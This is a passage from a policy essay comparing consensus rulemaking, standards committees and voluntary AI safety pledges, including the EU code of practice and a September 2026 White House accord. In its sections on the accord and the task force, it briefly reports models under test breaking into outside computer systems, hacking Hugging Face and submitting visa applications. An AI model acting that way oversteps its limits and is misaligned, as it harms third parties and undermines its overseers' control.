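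Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more bargaining power than it realised, because it could adopt the code without any signatures and make it the official way to judge compliance. Kroet likewise reports that the Commission can give the code formal force through a further legal act. A company that expected this would gain little by refusing to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati also predicted that American courts would treat a refusal to sign as negligence and award punitive damages. This prediction is much more speculative, since a company could defend itself by showing that its own precautions were as good as the code's.

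### Who signed

By August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the code, Google had committed to signing and Meta had not signed, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Google's Kent Walker still warned that the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains.

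It is unclear whether Meta was ever bargaining. Nemitz and Oueslati write that it announced in February 2025, months before there was a final text, that it would not sign. If that is right, no wording would have persuaded it to sign, and the drafters would have gained nothing by trying. In Corporate Europe Observatory's account, Meta's top lobbyist said it would not sign without significant changes. If so, Meta was bargaining, and the concessions of the next five months were not enough. Meta's Joel Kaplan eventually said that the code's "over-reach" would hold back advanced AI in Europe.

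xAI's choice suggests that safety testing was not what developers minded most. A non-profit representative who followed the talks told Corporate Europe Observatory that developers had resisted outside evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to" their resistance on copyright. The experts may have been able to keep outside evaluation in the code partly because developers were spending their influence elsewhere.

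The European Partnership for Democracy complained that Meta could opt out "without consequence". That was nearly true at first but is less so now, because since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on newer models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, it has to wait until August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). A company that has neither signed the code nor worked out its own way to comply therefore now risks a fine over a new model. The same powers apply to signatories, since signing the code does not prove that they follow it.

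### What taking part changed

Some changes seem to have resulted from good arguments. The first draft would have required a company's safety report for the AI Office to match the one it used for its own decisions. Some respondents warned that legal departments might then insist on approving staff research into risks before it began. The experts dropped the requirement and asked only that companies report their reasoning for releasing a model. The change also saved developers work, but campaigners who want companies to investigate dangers openly had good reason to accept it.

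Access and bargaining power better explain why the publication rules were weakened. Developers asked for less publication, and the drafters recorded their complaint as the reason for the first revision. This is the clearest case in the drafts of a request causing a change. Both later versions moved further in the developers' direction, although Hugging Face and many civil society groups wanted the opposite.

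But the developers did not control the text. After several private workshops with them, the experts made outside evaluation harder to avoid, as other participants had asked. They kept this change in the final text despite the industry's objections, and they also kept manipulation on the main list of risks. If access alone had decided the outcome, both provisions should have become weaker.

The cause of the change on discrimination is less certain. Google and Microsoft asked for the change and got it, but they made the request in papers to the member states' governments. Those governments may have passed it on to the experts, or the companies may also have raised it in a workshop. The experts could also have found the legal argument convincing on their own. The AI Office had already warned, in a note in the second draft, that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines. The identical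 wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated or copied from the same source, but much weaker evidence that they persuaded anyone.

Developers may also have influenced the text before the talks started. Marcus noted that the third draft drew largely on companies' existing safety practices and international commitments. An expert who expects developers to reject an unfamiliar duty may never propose it, and comparing drafts cannot reveal such omissions.

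The last three months are the hardest to judge. Participants sent their final written comments in March 2025, and the experts then worked on the text in private until July. Chatham House has called for a public report on how the code came about, including which meetings should be open and how drafters should deal with lobbying. That report could resolve much of the uncertainty if it included the minutes of the developers' workshops and every version written after March, and recorded who saw each version and when.

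## Does seeking consensus slow decisions?

The experts who wrote the EU code missed their deadline, but one case cannot show whether seeking agreement caused the delay, because nobody knows how long the Commission would have taken alone. American regulation allows a better comparison because federal agencies have negotiated a few rules but write most in the usual way.

### Negotiated regulations in the United States

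Harter proposed that the parties affected by a regulation write it together, and supporters promised that this would produce faster rules and fewer lawsuits. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) tested both promises. By the end of 1996, federal agencies had announced 67 such negotiations, of which 35 had led to final rules, 13 had been abandoned and 19 were pending. Agencies issued more than 47,000 final rules over the same period, so fewer than one in a thousand came from these negotiations.

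The 35 rules took an average of 835 days from the day the agency announced the negotiation. The quickest, on drawbridges over the Chicago River, took 179 days. The slowest, meant to protect farmworkers from pesticides, took nearly seven years, and one party left the talks.

Coglianese turned to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a comparison group because it had negotiated more rules than any other agency. Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong had already timed 150 of the EPA's more substantial rules from the late 1980s. They found that negotiation saved eleven months, but only four of the 150 rules were negotiated.

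| EPA rules | Number | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial rules, nearly all written in the usual way | 150 | 1,108 |
| Negotiated rules in the earlier study | 4 | 778 |
| All negotiated rules finished by 1996 | 12 | 1,013 |
| The same, plus three pending rules counted as if they had ended in December 1996 | 15 | 1,129 |

The time saved shrinks to about three months with all 12 rules and disappears with 15. Even the three months may come from the studies' different starting points. Kerwin and Furlong counted from when a rule entered the EPA's internal tracking system, while Coglianese counted from the public announcement, after much of the preparation. For the four rules that both studies timed, Coglianese's method gave an average more than four months shorter.

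In Coglianese's data, people challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules in court, compared with about 26% of all EPA rules and 35% of the significant ones under two major environmental laws. He found no analysis behind the claim, often repeated by officials and scholars, that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court.

Some of the challengers had taken part in the negotiations. The American Petroleum Institute helped negotiate a rule on cleaner petrol and sued within ten days of its publication, because the EPA planned to publish data about individual refiners. A trade association of tank truck companies, which had been left out, objected to the same rule because it made the companies liable for fuel they only transported. In a negotiation over wood furniture coatings, environmental groups and furniture makers agreed to list certain chemicals as "of potential concern", and three chemical industry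 associations that had not taken part challenged the list in court.

### Harter's reply

Harter disputed the counting in 1997 and again in 2000. He argued that a rule on leaks from chemical plants, which took 1,823 days, was slow because Congress had changed the underlying law after the negotiation. Coglianese accepted this but answered that new laws delay ordinary rules too. Excluding that rule lowers the average to about 940 days for the other 11, and excluding the farmworker rule as well lowers it to 781. With so few cases, one or two decisions about what to count can create or remove a saving of several months.

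Harter also thought Coglianese had ignored differences between lawsuits. This is a reasonable complaint about some of the six. In the chemical plant case, for example, most of the industry's objections were to parts of the final rule that nobody had negotiated. A lawsuit over a side issue burdens an agency less than one that threatens the whole rule.

The sample of 12 negotiated rules is too small to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If negotiated rules had the same 35% chance of a challenge as other significant rules, six or more of the 12 would still end up in court about a fifth of the time. But a government review had put the rate for negotiated rules at 20%, and at that rate six or more challenges would occur only about 2% of the time. The evidence is therefore good enough to reject the claim that negotiation nearly eliminates litigation.

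A more serious objection is that agencies may have negotiated their hardest rules, which would have been slow and contentious anyway. Coglianese replied that the EPA mostly negotiated rules of secondary importance, and that it classed 33% of its negotiated rules as "major", against 29% in the comparison group. The law also requires agencies to consider whether a committee is likely to reach consensus before negotiating, which, if anything, should have favoured negotiation in the comparison.

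In *Reg Neg Redux*, Schuck and Kochevar (2014) weighed the two sides and concluded that nobody had thoroughly refuted Coglianese's main findings, since many of Harter's objections concerned particular cases. They reached this conclusion even though Schuck had some reason to defend negotiated rulemaking, having proposed an early version of it in 1979.

Harter argued that speed and lawsuits were the wrong measures of negotiated rulemaking. He said that negotiated rules were stricter and cheaper to carry out because the people who had to follow them contributed practical knowledge. Coglianese (2001) answered in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* that Harter had no credible evidence for this.

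*Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) reports on a study of people who took part in negotiated and conventional EPA rulemakings. Those who negotiated said they had learned more, and they rated both the final rule and the process more highly. Of these participants, 95% also named something they disliked, so they were not simply being polite. Their satisfaction did not depend entirely on how much they thought they had gained from the rule.

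But the participants were judging rules they had helped write. As Coglianese later pointed out, they may be content with a rule that serves the public badly. Small groups also found the process more burdensome than large companies did, though Freeman and Langbein found no sign that this gave the companies more influence over the result than they have in ordinary rulemaking.

The findings that hold up are that negotiation takes about as long as the usual procedure, requires more concentrated work, and leaves participants better informed and more satisfied. Agencies seem to have decided that it was seldom worth the effort. They set up about seven negotiating committees a year in the 1990s and two to three a year from late 2007 to early 2013, according to Schuck and Kochevar. Congress had required 11 of the last 13 committees.

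Schuck and Kochevar think negotiation works best when a moderate number of parties are easy to identify and have clear, conflicting interests. Frontier model developers fit this description but the public does not, so an agency that wanted to negotiate a testing rule could spend months deciding who should speak for the public. When the Department of Education negotiated school standards in 2002, four non-profit organisations and a parent sued over who was on the negotiating committee.

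### What money did to internet standards

Coglianese compared negotiation with another procedure, but he could not isolate the effect of having more at stake. The economist Timothy Simcoe measured that effect in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which worked by consensus throughout and writes many of the technical standards that computers use to communicate. Its early members were mostly academics and government researchers, but companies joined during the 1990s as the internet became commercial.

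Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, followed 2,601 proposals that IETF committees received between 1993 and 2003. He measured each committee's commercial stakes by the percentage of organisations with ".com" or ".net" addresses among those whose staff had written to its email list in the past year. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. A committee with many "suits" was probably working on something companies wanted to sell.

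Committees with more corporate participants might have been slower because they worked on harder problems. To account for this, Simcoe used as a control the IETF papers that offer information or describe experiments. These papers go through the same steps as standards, often in the same committee, but the IETF does not endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If technical difficulty caused the delays, both types of document should have taken longer in those committees.

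Each additional percentage point in the share of commercial participants ("suits") added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the unendorsed papers. That share rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight extra months for a typical standard. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012), the published version of the article, also attributes the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain.

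The exact figure depends on the method. When Simcoe compared only documents from the same committee, the effect fell to 5.4 days per point, or a little over five months in all. When he allowed for the possibility that committees had turned their most controversial standards into unendorsed papers, it rose to 12.3 days, or about a year. The effect was in the same direction in all of these estimates. The delays were worst in areas such as applications, where companies were inventing new products fastest.

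Proposals with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer than those from companies, again compared with the unendorsed papers. Simcoe suggests these authors had less to trade. A company can give way on one standard in return for support on another, or offer a licence to its patents, but a professor who works on a single standard can do neither. An advocacy group on an AI testing committee would be in the same position.

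But conflict only partly explains why standards took so long. The unendorsed papers were also slow, averaging 595 days against 774 for standards. Volunteers who revise drafts between meetings take a long time even when nobody has a reason to obstruct them. Simcoe also had no similar body that decided without consensus to compare against, so his results show that commercial stakes slow a consensus process, but not how much time another process would have saved.

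### Why waiting can pick the better proposal

Delay can improve the result. In Simcoe's model, committee members keep improving their proposals, so waiting is useful until the likely improvement is no longer worth the lost time. Members wait too long if the winner gains a private advantage, such as royalties, and cannot cheaply compensate the others, because each loser then prefers another round in which its own proposal might win.

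Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, studied another benefit of waiting. They modeled consensus as a war of attrition in which each side knows the quality of its own proposal but not its rival's. The side with the better proposal usually holds out longer because it has more to gain from winning, so waiting helps the committee identify the better proposal without having to judge either one.

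Suppose two developers propose different safety tests as the standard. If the committee adopts a developer's test, that developer gains between nothing and $12 million, with every amount equally likely and better tests worth more. Each month of deadlock costs each developer $500,000. The dispute lasts four months on average, and the better test wins. A coin toss would settle the dispute immediately but pick the worse test half the time.

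| Average value, in millions | Waiting for one side to give in | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the chosen test to its sponsor | $8 | $6 |
| Cost of the deadlock to both sponsors | $4 | $0 |
| What the sponsors keep | $4 | $6 |
| Value to the public, at five times the sponsor's | $40 | $30 |

The sponsors would be better off with the coin toss. But the public gains $10 million from the better test, so the two groups together gain $8 million from waiting, before counting the harm to the public from four months without a standard. If that harm is more than $2 million a month, the coin toss is better overall.

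Most of the delay comes from disputes between two good proposals. In this example, the sponsor of a test worth $6 million would give up after about five months, while the sponsor of one worth $10.8 million would hold out for nearly three years. Farrell and Simcoe found that a neutral person who breaks deadlocks can help, even without being able to tell which proposal is better. A short wait gives sponsors of the weakest proposals time to drop out, and the neutral person then spares the sponsors of strong proposals a long fight.

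The argument depends on the side with the better test holding out longer. If a large developer can wait longer than a university team because it is richer, the committee may adopt the developer's test even if it is worse. A war of attrition also favors tests that are valuable to their sponsors, and a developer may value a test because its own models pass it easily.

### The European standards that came late

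Europe's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff, but leaves much of the technical detail to standards written by a consensus committee. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards by the end of April 2025 on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and accuracy.

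Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed that date, and its chair said in spring 2025 that the work would continue into 2026. National standards bodies send the experts, and Corporate Europe Observatory counted more than half of the members as coming from companies or consultancies. The committee also could not simply copy existing international standards, because those mostly dealt with risks to the organisation that uses AI, while the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights.

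In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, and gave the missing standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | Latest start in the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

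The heads of large European firms had openly asked for a two-year pause a few months earlier, but this is not evidence that anyone stalled inside JTC 21. While the original dates stood, a company that sold high-risk systems had good reason to want the standards early, because without them it would have had to find its own way to prove compliance, though it had less reason to hurry if it expected a postponement.

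The proposal would have changed these incentives. Once the Commission confirmed that the standards or other suitable guidance were ready, the duties would have started after a transition period, even if that was earlier than the dates in the table. A company that disliked the duties could have delayed them, at most until the final date, by slowing the committee down. Fixed dates would avoid this if companies believed the dates would hold.

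Outsiders have trouble judging whether anyone is stalling, because they cannot easily follow the committee's work. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has looked into how openly these standards are made. Publishing drafts and objections might bring in more comments and slow the experts further, but it would also show whether a company that kept objecting had proposed an alternative.

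### The British bill that has not arrived

The British government postponed a law on AI although no committee had missed a deadline. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the plan that July. Ministers then put off consulting on a bill, but from December 2024 to February 2025 they consulted on a separate question, whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted work.

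On 30 November 2026 the office of the current prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated that countries should agree on such principles before there is a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

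A common set of principles could spare developers from conflicting national rules, and a country that acts alone may fear that developers will go elsewhere. But any G20 government can refuse to agree, so a British bill that waits for agreement has no fixed date. Parliament could prepare a bill during the talks and set a date for it to take effect if the talks failed. This would also give developers a reason to support the common principles.

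### What goes with faster decisions

A deadline seems to help mainly when missing it has consequences. The EU code was late but was still finished before developers' duties began, and those duties began on time. JTC 21 missed its deadline by much longer, and the Commission proposed to postpone the duties. Two cases are weak evidence, particularly because JTC 21's standards had to cover many more kinds of system. Simple comparisons of negotiations with and without deadlines could also mislead, because US agencies with tight deadlines may avoid negotiation altogether, as Coglianese notes the Food and Drug Administration did for food labels.

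The default rule has better support in theory than in data, since none of these studies compared similar talks with and without one.

A committee can still be slow after it stops requiring unanimity. The IETF requires only "rough consensus", and the chair of each committee decides whether it exists, yet commercial conflict still added months. CEN and CENELEC went further in October 2025, when they allowed a standard that had won an earlier ballot to skip the usual final vote and let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts. These changes save time, but people who lost an argument, including those who were right, have fewer chances to reopen it.

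Neutral drafters look more promising. The 13 experts behind the EU code could settle a point after hearing the objections, whereas members of a standards committee write the text and can also delay it. Farrell and Simcoe's result is a reason to expect neutral drafting to save time. The drawback is that the outcome depends heavily on who appoints the drafters and who can reach them in private.

Speed matters more when the subject changes quickly. Simcoe found that internet standards that took longer were cited more often, but this may be because the delay improved them or only because people argued longer over important ones. A good internet standard can last for decades, while a safety test may not last a year, as AISI learned with its hardest range. A committee that spends two extra years choosing the best test could easily end up with one that every new model passes. For AI testing, it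 would usually be better to adopt an adequate test by a fixed date and let a neutral body replace it on a regular schedule.

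## Are agreements without penalties kept?

Developers and governments can agree quickly when companies face no penalty for breaking the agreement. The EU code took more than nine months to draft, while the safety accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 took less than two weeks from the first conversation to the signatures. The accord's value depends on whether the companies keep their promises, and the pledges of 2023 and 2024 are old enough to give some indication of whether they will.

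### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 President Joe Biden invited seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight voluntary commitments, and the administration promised in return to develop an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

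The companies promised to let insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, and to share what they learned with governments and one another. They would protect unreleased model weights from theft, reward people who reported flaws, and help users recognise AI-generated images and sound. They would report publicly on what their models could do and how they had tested them, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer. The commitments would last until regulations covered the same issues. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press at the time that some commitments called for outside oversight but did not settle who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

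The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best, so neither would have covered a weaker model with one dangerous skill.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers made a more specific promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and explain what it would do if a model crossed one. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk back below the threshold. In principle, this settled what must follow a dangerous result, the hardest of the four levels of agreement, but each company chose its own thresholds.

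### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) looked for evidence that companies had kept the 2023 pledges. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined the documents that companies published after the Seoul summit.

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
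|---|---|---|
| What they scored | Evidence of action by 16 companies | Promises in 12 companies' frameworks |
| Items | 30, each scored yes or no | 65, with different weights |
| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Typical score | 53% (average) | 18% (median) |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |

#### The White House pledges

For the first study, researchers split the eight commitments into items such as "does the company have a programme to detect insider threats?" They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and gave a point for each item with enough evidence. For six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned full marks, so most of the commitments could be kept and documented.

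The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all of which had signed in the first round. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A company could score zero in this study and still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. If all the documents are accurate, the companies on average kept somewhere between 53% and 100% of what they had promised, a range too wide to show much about how well they complied. Some of the low scorers mostly build products on other companies' models, so they have few weights to protect. Apple had signed only about five months before the study's cut-off.

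The method can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and her co-authors used no leaks or press reports, so they could not find failures that companies kept quiet. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a September 2026 *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Those events came after the study period, but OpenAI was the study's top scorer, and a search of company publications would miss this kind of problem.

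The scores also don't show that the pledges changed anything. The AI search tool looked for anything a company had done since the start of 2023, so a company could earn points for work it had finished before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, listing what they did about each one and what they would not have done without it.

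#### The safety frameworks

The easiest Seoul promise to check was that each company would publish a framework. By 2025, eight of the 20 companies had not done so, including all three Chinese companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes these as models for the pledge. So at most nine companies wrote their first framework after the summit.

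This is the best sign that a pledge changed what companies did, but it is not conclusive. During the same months, California was debating SB 1047 and the EU was starting work on its code, so some companies may have been preparing for a law. Eight companies published nothing, which shows how easily a company can ignore even a simple public promise.

Stelling and her co-authors, most of them from the research organisation SaferAI, then assessed how much the published frameworks commit companies to do, using criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, although the Seoul pledge had been largely about thresholds. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms.

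Most companies also wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". A company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep its promise without pausing. Several companies measured the risk from their models against the risk from competitors' models, so standards could fall across the industry without anyone breaking a commitment. Some companies weakened their frameworks in later versions without a clear justification.

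These scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Other industries had decades to develop their practices, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had helped write the benchmark. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The companies could therefore have promised much more without developing new practices.

The study measures what companies promised, and a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still giving American and British government testers access to their models, though no rule required it. But the way Google DeepMind released new models made civil society groups worry that it was failing to meet its commitments.

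### The White House accord of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models under test had got into outside computer systems. On 4 August, officials met developers to discuss a framework for government review of advanced models before launch, and had no plans to make the details public, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

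The idea for the text that companies signed eight weeks later came from a conversation that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had at a state dinner for China's president, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He had been sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and circulated a draft. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and government officials had also helped to shape the text.

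#### What the companies promised

The document is called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though some reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

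- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These should cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not get into computer systems "in unintended ways".
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work.
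- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They accepted that turning the four steps into law might eventually make sense, and committed to the steps regardless.

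The accord is stronger on internal oversight than the earlier pledges. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of 12 frameworks gave internal auditors no role, and that most companies had no senior executive dedicated to risk. The accord at least addresses the first gap.

The four new commitments are weaker on disclosure than the 2023 pledge, which included public reports on models' abilities and safety tests. The findings now go to a committee of the company's own board, and the company doesn't have to publish them or give them to the government. The new commitments also contain nothing like the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous, and they don't include the government review before launch that officials had discussed in August. The idea of a review may have survived in separate talks, since those meetings were private.

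#### Who signed and who was there

Trump signed with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX), Zuckerberg and Huang. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch and both companies had been among the six best performers on the 2023 pledges.

*Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the guests at the lunch, all of them executives or officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was at his company's annual conference, so Brockman went to the lunch instead. No advocacy groups were on the list. In the EU talks, these groups had complained of unequal access, but they could at least comment on three drafts.

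#### What "morally binding" meant

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". He also called it "almost like a constitution", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Nobody announced a way to enforce it. Asked about misuse of AI, Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could act, and Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Trump added that it was very hard for somebody to come in and examine such complex models, although the companies promised that same day to let outside auditors do so.

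A company that breaks the accord risks bad publicity and the president's displeasure, both of which may matter to it. In a September poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But the president may not judge companies strictly. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation makes it harder for the public to rely on the president's judgement, though it does not prove that OpenAI will get lenient treatment.

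In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", because the consequences of incidents would grow as models improved.

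### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). An incident at Anthropic prompted its first action. A State Department spokesman said a model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

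The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it until about mid-February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess three kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological dangers, and loss of control over models.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force's leaders and the companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the five steps the White House published. The last column below shows what someone outside the company could verify.

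| Deadline | Step | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little beyond the company's own description |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and record, if the company discloses them |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap, and later whether the company kept to it |
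| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Nothing, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check that the company is complying | Whether they met, if the company says so |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that still calls the accord "nonbinding", and no one has announced a penalty for missing a deadline. Each company writes its own timeline for completing the technical controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and there is no common deadline for correcting the faults they find. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any models.

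The companies will probably meet the December dates, because hiring an auditor costs them little and failing to hire one would be embarrassing. Four of the six were also among the best performers on the 2023 pledges. But Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord, so meeting the dates will be weak evidence that it changed their behaviour. An auditor's report that criticised a company, followed by a delayed release, would be much better evidence.

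### The Dumfries House Principles

In the same week, several developers signed ten principles in Britain. King Charles III had invited them and others to Dumfries House in Scotland about two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on British–American relations, drafted the text. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories. Microsoft had stayed out of the White House accord.

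The signatories promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. Other principles concern prudence, fairness, human dignity and the environment. The King said the talks had included "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but also a willingness to listen. The process may therefore have involved some of the deliberation that Gutmann and Thompson recommend.

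The principles seem hard to check. "Safe by design" does not identify a test, a threshold or a person who decides, and two companies could sign it with very different models in mind. "Transparent" could mean publishing test results or merely telling users they are talking to a machine. LaCasse adds that it is unclear whether the principles bind the signatories. A neutral drafter avoids the awkwardness of a company writing its own rules, but does not make the text more precise. The principles would be easier to judge if each signatory published a list of what it had changed to meet them, as Wang and colleagues recommend for all such pledges.

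### The case that pledges matter

Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that a public promise changes what people expect of a company. Once several developers publish safety frameworks, customers, employees and journalists can ask the others why they have none. The growth in frameworks after Seoul supports this, though such pressure was evidently not enough to make the eight companies without one publish. Expectations also had more effect on whether companies published a framework than on what they put in it.

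A pledge can also shape the law. Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice and later became part of the EU code and SB 53. Companies could not easily object that adopting them was impossible, because many had already done so. The accord might likewise bring outside audits and board committees into law.

A law that enforces a voluntary pledge can be as vague as the pledge. SB 53 allows fines when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework commits a company only to "consider" pausing, the attorney general may have nothing to enforce. SB 53 is also a California law, whereas the federal government obtained the 2023 pledges. Biden issued an executive order, but the next administration rescinded it, and more than three years after the first pledges, Congress has still not replaced them with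 a statute.

The third argument is that a company may be deceiving people if it advertises a promise while breaking it. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, a claim of deception needs a statement specific enough to be false, and few of the earlier promises were. It would be hard to prove that a company had failed to "empower" its safety staff, or that its internal controls were not "robust". But if a company announced that it had hired an independent auditor by 31 December and had not, the statement would be plainly false. The December dates may therefore have given the accord more legal weight than its drafters intended, at least for the steps that outsiders can observe.

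The FTC might still hesitate to bring such a case, because its chairman helps lead the task force that agreed on the dates. Private plaintiffs can instead sue under a statute that already forbids the harm, without having to show that the company broke a pledge. According to Duball, a class action over the Hugging Face incident accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law.

### The case that pledges take the place of law

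Critics think companies make promises to avoid rules. Hersey described the developers' voluntary testing as part of an attempt to prevent strict American and British rules. In bargaining terms, a company gains from any promise that makes a law less likely, even if it does not mean to keep the promise. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the harm to Americans.

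The accord's timing fits this explanation. It came five weeks before the midterm elections, when the administration was under pressure over AI safety, and Trump promised the same day not to support "guardrails" or other restrictions on AI. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes.

The earlier pledges are weaker evidence for the critics. After 2023 the EU adopted its AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier models. Congress passed nothing comparable, but it was deadlocked for other reasons, including the dispute over whether federal rules should override state laws. Nothing in the record shows that Congress would have acted without the pledges.

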